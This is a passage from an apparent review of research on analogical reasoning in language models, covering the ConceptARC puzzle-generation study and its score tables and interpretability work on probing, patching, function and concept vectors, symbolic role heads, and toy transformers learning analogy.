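Testing a rule on more grids is a direct way to find out whether it is unintended. Claude's rule for the middle colour could work on one test row but would probably not work on all of ten. ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, and it has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by writing a program that generates puzzles. It builds each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with small red markers in and around it. If the program selects the markers inside the rectangle and turns them green, the result is an "inside and outside" puzzle. If it selects the objects above a reference object instead, the result is an "above and below" puzzle.

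In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that anyone could generate interesting variations automatically without a system that already understood the concepts. Mondorf and colleagues avoided the need for such a system by building the concepts into their program by hand, as limits on which parts could be combined.

The November 2026 study has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. A reviewer checked all 1,600 and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent rule or examples that didn't determine the rule. The team fixed those, and a second reviewer then accepted all but four. A reviewer who didn't know the labels named the intended concept for 97% of the puzzles.

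Mondorf and colleagues ran eight open-weight reasoning models three times each. They also ran them on the original ConceptARC puzzles:

| Model | New puzzles | Original puzzles | Reasoning limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.48% | 86.67% | 49,152 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.00% | 79.03% | 49,152 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.41% | 74.86% | 49,152 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.89% | 70.56% | 49,152 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.07% | 62.01% | 49,152 |
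| Qwen3-32B | 10.50% | 25.56% | 20,480 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 7.06% | 22.57% | 15,360 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.04% | 13.89% | 20,480 |

The number in most of these names is the model's size in billions of parameters, so the table helps separate the effect of size from that of a newer generation. Size matters within a generation. Qwen3.5-27B has three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B and, with the same limit on reasoning, scored nearly twice as high.

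Model generation made a bigger difference. Qwen3-32B is larger than Qwen3.5-27B but scored 10.50%, about a sixth of the smaller model's score. Even the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored three times as high as Qwen3-32B.

That comparison puts the older Qwen3 models at a disadvantage, because their shorter context windows, which must hold both the prompt and the reply, left them less than half as much room to reason. A model that ran out of room had to answer at once. More room would probably have helped Qwen3-32B, but it is very unlikely to have closed a gap of 53 points. When Beger and colleagues raised o3 from low to medium effort on the digit version of ConceptARC, its score rose by about nine points.

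"Generation" also covers everything Alibaba changed between the two releases. Better training in reasoning or more ARC-style puzzles in the training data would raise the scores, and the scores can't show how much each contributed.

### One test grid or all ten

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93.21% of the new puzzles, but all ten for only 23.17%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently.

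The model solved all ten grids for 23% of the puzzles, some but not all for 70%, and none for 7%. This result lies between two extremes. If the model had either known the right rule for a puzzle and applied it without error, or had nothing to go on, it would have solved all ten grids for about 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles.

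An unintended or incomplete rule would produce this kind of partial success, but so would the right rule applied with occasional mistakes. A solver that gets one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten for only about 35% of puzzles. One with o3's error rate when it stated an intended rule (4%) would solve all ten for about 66%. Such mistakes probably account for some of the 70%, but the study doesn't show how much, because Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state their rules.

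Flawed puzzles could also lower the all-ten score. To check for this, Mondorf and colleagues counted the puzzles in which at least one model solved each grid, even if no single model solved all ten, and found 69%. The best model's all-ten score is only 23%, so it fails on many solvable puzzles. The remaining 31% of puzzles each have at least one grid that no model solved, and could be hard or faulty.

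The number of examples matters too. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the example pairs alone. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when trained on three pairs per puzzle, and for 58.3% when trained on 24. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the language models, which saw only three pairs, but they are consistent with the idea that several rules can fit three examples and that more examples rule out the wrong ones.

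### Why were the old puzzles easier?

Every model did better on the original ConceptARC puzzles than on the new ones, by 23 points on average. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles to be easier than the old ones, or at least no harder, so they suspect that some models had been trained on the old set.

The scores by concept don't fit that explanation very well. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell by only 15 points on "center" puzzles (from 98% to 83%), but by 59 points on "same and different" (from 96% to 36%) and 58 points on counting (from 91% to 33%). If the model had learned the old puzzles in training, it's not obvious why that would help so much more with counting than with finding the centre. The old counting puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as coloured stripes on top of the input grid, which may be harder to work out.

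Both causes probably contribute. The study reports no scores from people on the new puzzles, which would help a lot. If people also found the new counting puzzles hard, the drop would be weak evidence about the effect of training data. The study's reviewers judged whether the puzzles were valid, which is different from solving them unaided.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models so that others can repeat their results. This excludes the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, dates from February 2026 and is small enough to run on modest hardware, so its score of 63.48% is probably well below what the best models of late 2026 would get.

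## What happens inside a model that solves an analogy

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used, and the rule it states may not be the one it used. Researchers can check more directly by examining the numbers inside the model while it works. Webb and colleagues couldn't do this with GPT-3, but later studies used models with downloadable weights, most of them released in 2024. Researchers on both sides of the dispute took part in these studies. Webb co-wrote one that found symbol-like mechanisms, and Stevenson, who had compared models with children, co-wrote two that found limits to how abstract such mechanisms are.

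### Reading a state and changing it

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Researchers call a token's list after a given layer its hidden state. Each layer adds information to the hidden state, partly through attention heads, which are units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

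Probing means reading information out of a model's hidden states. A researcher records the states for many prompts, trains a small classifier to tell types of prompts apart, such as antonym prompts from category prompts, and tests it on new prompts. If the classifier succeeds, the states contain that information, but the model may never use it.

Patching means changing a model's internal state to see how its output changes. Suppose a prompt pairs hot with cold and big with small, then asks for the partner of clean. A corrupted version pairs house with cold and eagle with small, which are not opposites. The researcher runs the first prompt, saves the output of one attention head, and inserts it while the model processes the corrupted version. If this raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 40%, that head's output has an effect of 35 percentage points.

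Only an intervention of this kind can show that a model uses what it stores. Researchers can also switch off attention heads, block attention from one token to another, or steer the model by adding a list of numbers to a state. Interventions can mislead too, because an artificial state may make a model do things it would never do on its own. They are most convincing when researchers predict a specific change in the answer beforehand.

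### Finding the relation and carrying it over

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on problems like "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", whose answer is George Orwell. They dropped problems if the model couldn't correctly complete direct prompts about the facts, such as "The author of 1984 is". They also dropped problems that the model could solve without Jane Austen in the prompt, since "1984 is to" may be enough to produce Orwell. For each model, they then sampled 500 problems it got right and 500 it got wrong.

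They first blocked the final token from reading parts of the prompt. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking Jane Austen or *1984* in the middle and upper layers clearly hurt performance. By the middle layers, the state for "Jane Austen" seems to hold most of what the model needs from the first pair.

To find out what information a model's hidden states held, researchers moved them into another prompt that led the model to describe them in words. The states held facts about Jane Austen and *1984* whether or not the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, the relation between book and author was much more likely to be missing from the middle and upper layers.

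They then tried to repair the failed problems in two ways. First, they changed the prompt by replacing the source pair with one from a solved problem that had the same relation. For example, they might replace *Persuasion* and Jane Austen with another book and its author. Then, for problems that were still wrong, they copied the hidden state of the second item into the position of the word "as".

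| Repair | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source pair (share of all failures fixed) | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Patch (share of the remaining failures fixed) | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Both repairs together | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The patch uses only information the model had already computed, so in those cases the information hadn't reached the place where the model needed it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation and then apply it easily. The patching figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best-performing combination of layers. The repairs also covered only three relations (author, composer and official language), and 38% to 50% of the failures weren't fixed by either one.

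These results fall between the two extremes in the dispute. The models form a relation and use it, even on problems that Lee and colleagues had screened for shortcuts, but they lose it often enough that a model can solve an analogy with one source and fail with an equivalent source.

### "Opposite" in English, in French and in multiple choice

If a model has a general idea of "opposite", the same internal pattern should appear whatever format a question takes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) tested this in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They started from function vectors, which other researchers had discovered. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads that patching has shown to push the model towards the right answer. Adding the antonym vector while the model processes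 "fast:" makes it write "slow".

Function vectors depend on the question's format. Antonym questions in English and French produced similar vectors, but the vectors for multiple-choice antonym questions were more like those for multiple-choice category questions than those for open antonym questions. So Opiełka and colleagues searched for heads whose output stays similar for the same relation across formats. They call the sum of the best three heads' outputs a concept vector. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, concept vectors for the same relation averaged 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

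Concept vectors sometimes represented the right concept even when the model's answer was wrong. They were also poor at getting a model to perform a task. When the prompt had no examples, the function vector made the 70-billion-parameter model produce the antonym 58% of the time, compared with 2% for the concept vector.

The follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), covers seven relations, including cause and effect, and adds two Qwen 2.5 models. The heads that drive answers are nearly separate from the heads that hold format-independent concepts. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of one kind and the top 20 of the other had between zero and four heads in common.

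One steering test shows the difference well. The prompt mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and then gave the word "salty". Without any steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word and 2% to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added an antonym vector that they had taken from one of three kinds of prompt:

| Prompts the vector came from | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
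|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector encoded both the relation and the format, while the concept vector encoded little except the relation. This is close to Gentner's idea of keeping relations and discarding attributes. But the concept vector's effects were usually smaller, and it worked only when the prompt already contained the concept. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract relations but seem to solve these problems mainly with mechanisms tied to the format.

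This is the best evidence from inside a model for the critics' view, but the two formats must use somewhat different machinery, because a multiple-choice answer is a letter in brackets rather than a word like "sweet". The models in the 2025 study also got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, despite using format-specific machinery. But a model with a separate route for each familiar format would do well until it met an unfamiliar one, much as GPT-4 did until Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the digit matrices.

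### No general "next"

The 2025 study also looked for the concepts "previous" and "next", which the shuffled alphabet tests. Some prompts used known lists, such as the days of the week. Others used rows of letters or words mixed with dots and a star. In the row ". a c . * b . d", the previous letter is c, the last one before the star, and the next letter is b, the first one after it.

The 70-billion-parameter model got 98% right on the known lists and 62% on the rows. Yet the outputs of its attention heads grouped by the known list involved, or by whether the items were words or letters, and no head's outputs grouped by "previous" and "next" across these tasks. The best head scored 0.16 on a measure of that grouping, compared with 0.75 for relations like antonym.

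Opiełka and colleagues linked this to Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles. They gave the same model puzzles about "next" in increasingly unfamiliar alphabets:

| Alphabet | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 4% |
| 2 letters moved | 10% | 4% |
| 5 letters moved | 5% | 4% |
| 10 letters moved | 0% | 4% |
| 20 letters moved | 0% | 4% |
| Symbols | 15% | 10% |

This supports the suspicion that GPT-3 could apply "next" to cold, cool, warm and hot because it already knew that order, but the evidence is thin. There were about 20 prompts per alphabet, so 35% is around seven correct answers, and a model that fails most puzzles in the ordinary alphabet has little accuracy to lose. The search could also find only concepts stored as a consistent direction among the numbers, and a model that gets 62% on the rows might store "next" in a more complicated way.

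### Roles that work like symbols

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that a model can't solve by recalling a familiar list. Each prompt arranges random tokens from the model's vocabulary by one of two rules, ABA or ABB. With invented words in place of the tokens, a prompt might contain "blick dax blick" and "wug fep wug", followed by "tog mip". The examples follow ABA, so the answer is "tog". Under ABB, it would be "mip". Llama 3.1 70B got 95% right after two examples.

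Yang and colleagues found attention heads that do the job in three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within an example and mark each by its role, such as A or B. The role works like *x* in algebra, because it stays the same whichever word fills it.
2. Heads in the middle layers check which role completed the earlier examples and predict that it comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has that role in the current line, and the model writes it.

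Their patching test checks whether an attention head carries a word or the word's role in the pattern. One prompt follows ABA and ends with "tog mip", and another follows ABB and ends with "mip tog". The right answer to both is "tog", which is the first word of the last line in the ABA prompt and the second in the ABB prompt. The test copies a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word, the answer stays "tog". If it carries the role, the model should lean towards "mip", the second word in its own line. Heads in the early and middle layers carried the role. In a similar test with swapped words, the late heads carried the word itself.

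When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect. They also trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, and it was more than 98% accurate on completely different tokens.

No other study of a model's internals supports Webb and colleagues' side as strongly, because the patch was predicted to produce a particular wrong answer and it pushed the model towards that answer. A system that only matched new prompts to similar text would not be expected to behave this way with random tokens. However, the heads' outputs kept some information about the particular word, so the roles aren't purely symbolic.

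The main limit is that the rules, ABA and ABB, depend only on which tokens are the same, and models were already good at carrying sameness over to new symbols. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter puzzles about successors and predecessors and in word analogies about antonyms and synonyms. But the word analogies relied on partly different heads from the other tasks and from each other, so the tasks share the three stages more than they share specific heads. Repeating the patching with a shuffled alphabet would be a harder test.

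Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three families of models as the number of examples grew. The stages were already operating before the models were accurate. Patching in states from a prompt with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% when the original prompt had one example, and from 1% to 56% when it had none. So the examples seem mostly to strengthen a mechanism the model already has. A model can therefore score low with one example despite having a good deal of ability, which supports those who blame test conditions for some failures.

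The findings of Yang's and Opiełka's groups only appear to conflict, because the groups tested different kinds of abstraction. Yang and colleagues found that their middle-layer heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores correlate at 0.86), and Opiełka and colleagues found that those heads are tied to the question's format. The heads apparently generalize across the words that fill the roles but not across question layouts. This is real generalization, but it is narrower than what people usually mean by understanding a relation.

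### Structure in stories and grids

For longer problems, researchers have mostly read hidden states without changing them. Lee and colleagues gave models a source story, an analogous story, and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a probe distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower in earlier layers, so the distinction seems to develop as the model processes the text.

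They also measured how well two stories line up. For each token in the source story, they found the most similar hidden state in the other story, then checked whether the match also held in the other direction. The score is the number of mutual matches divided by the length of the shorter story, so 12 matches between stories of 40 and 30 tokens would give 0.4. In one analogous pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". The source lined up better with the analogous story than with the distractor when the model chose correctly, but the reverse was true in most layers when it chose wrongly.

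This alignment resembles the one-to-one matching in Gentner's theory and, as the theory predicts, it appears between things that aren't alike on the surface. But better alignment could be a by-product of whatever makes the model choose correctly. Nobody has artificially improved the alignment to see whether the answers improve.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* compared probes with prompts more directly, but its title overstates what the comparison shows. One task was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". A probe on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.93 out of 1, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. But a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually sit close together. The probe may have relied on position, a clue missing from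 the prompt because the researchers had shuffled the candidates. On a task closer to analogy, matching stories that illustrate the same proverb, the probe and the prompt both scored about 0.35, so there was no sign that the small models held information their answers didn't show.

Only the grid-puzzle study examined the hidden states of models from 2026. After testing models on their 1,600 new puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of the third example pair, when the model has everything it needs to work out the rule. They repeated this with eight sets of examples per puzzle and averaged the results.

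They then measured which puzzles had similar states. Take a puzzle that recolours objects, another that also recolours them, and a third that moves them. The measure is how often the two recolouring puzzles are closer to each other than the first is to the third, and 50% is chance. Each puzzle has four labels, and these are the results for Qwen3.5-27B at layer 39:

| Puzzles grouped by | Separation |
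|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolour, remove or move | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting the objects | 57.7% |

In the early layers, layout separated the puzzles best, so the model seems to represent what a grid looks like before what has to be done with it. To check whether puzzles with the same operation simply look alike, for example because recolouring changes few cells, Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that matched closely on features like grid size, colours and number of changed cells. Separation by operation fell only to 71.6%. The visual features alone, without the model, gave 59.96%. The team describes similar trends for Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-9B.

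This favours a moderate kind of abstraction. The model groups puzzles that need the same operation, even when their rules and scenes differ. It groups them less well by the concepts they were meant to test, and worst by how the rule picks out objects, which is what "inside and outside" depends on.

Mondorf and colleagues say that the link with behaviour is only correlational. A small network they trained from scratch separated the puzzles by operation 86.2% of the time, much better than Qwen3.5-27B, but it solved only 17.59% of the test grids, compared with Qwen's 63.48%. The two models aren't strictly comparable, because the small network learns a separate code for each puzzle during training. Still, a system can organise puzzles neatly by operation yet be bad at solving them. To test whether Qwen uses this organisation, researchers could shift its state towards, say, the recolouring group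 and check whether it starts to recolour things.

### How analogy arises in training

Existing models reveal little about where these abilities come from, because their training text is too large and varied to control. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, most with one layer and one attention head, on made-up facts. The facts describe two groups of entities, with the same pattern of relations within each group, as in the analogy between the solar system and the atom. A special token, *f*, means "the counterpart of". The network is trained on most of the counterpart pairs and has to work out the rest.

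The network learned in three stages. It memorised the facts, then learned to chain them together (if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father, Ann is Cara's grandmother), and only later learned analogy. Analogy was also much more fragile. It never appeared when there were too few kinds of relation to tell the entities apart, or when the network was trained on only a tenth of the counterparts. A training setting that discourages large weights helped at low values, but a high value prevented analogy, though chaining still worked. In some runs the network learned analogy and then lost it.

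The mechanism is simple enough to draw. Imagine that the network places each entity on a map:

| | Centre | Orbiting body |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Sun (1, 2) | Planet (4, 2) |
| Atom | Nucleus (1, 5) | Electron (4, 5) |

Both groups have the same shape, so one step, *f* = (0, 3), leads from the sun to the nucleus and from the planet to the electron. Minegishi and colleagues found that the network first arranges the groups this way and then answers by adding *f* to the entity's position. They tracked the arrangement with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between counterparts, which is 3² + 3² = 18 on this map if each pair counts once. The energy dropped sharply before the network became good at analogy.

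Minegishi and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, which had to find counterparts from relations listed in the prompt. The energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. They acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. The toy task is also unusually easy, since real analogies rarely match perfectly and never come with a token that marks them.

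Larger networks got steadily better at chaining facts but not at analogy. Networks with a width of 64 (the length of each hidden state) almost never learned analogy, those with widths of 128 and 256 did so more often, and those with a width of 512 had more difficulty again. Deeper networks also did worse until the researchers changed the learning rate, so some of these failures came from how the networks were trained. The result suggests that size alone doesn't guarantee better analogical reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that bigger language models are better at it.

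### Older and newer models

No study has looked inside successive generations of a leading model to see what changed as its analogy scores rose. Yang and colleagues come closest, having studied 13 models from four families. GPT-2, released in 2019, did badly on the ABA task, and its four versions showed no robust sign of the heads that assign roles. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect on the task when given ten examples, and had heads for all three stages.

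Yang and colleagues suggest that the machinery may appear only above a certain scale of model or training data. Evidence from the models they tested points more to data and training than to the number of parameters, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma 2 has 2 billion. This is evidence that models changed internally between 2019 and 2024, but that change can't explain the gains since, because the 2024 models already had the machinery and still did badly on shuffled alphabets.

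The models with the biggest recent gains are also the hardest to study. Outsiders can't patch GPT-5.4 or Claude, which is why *When Models Know More Than They Say* could only prompt GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Reasoning models are also hard to study because they do much of their work over thousands of tokens of intermediate text, and Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's state before it had written any of that text. A model without a general "next" in its hidden states could still solve shuffled alphabets by writing out the order and looking letters up. Running Opiełka and colleagues' search for "next" on a recent open model, once when it must answer immediately and once after it has reasoned, would help to show whether the model has a general "next" or relies on the written order.
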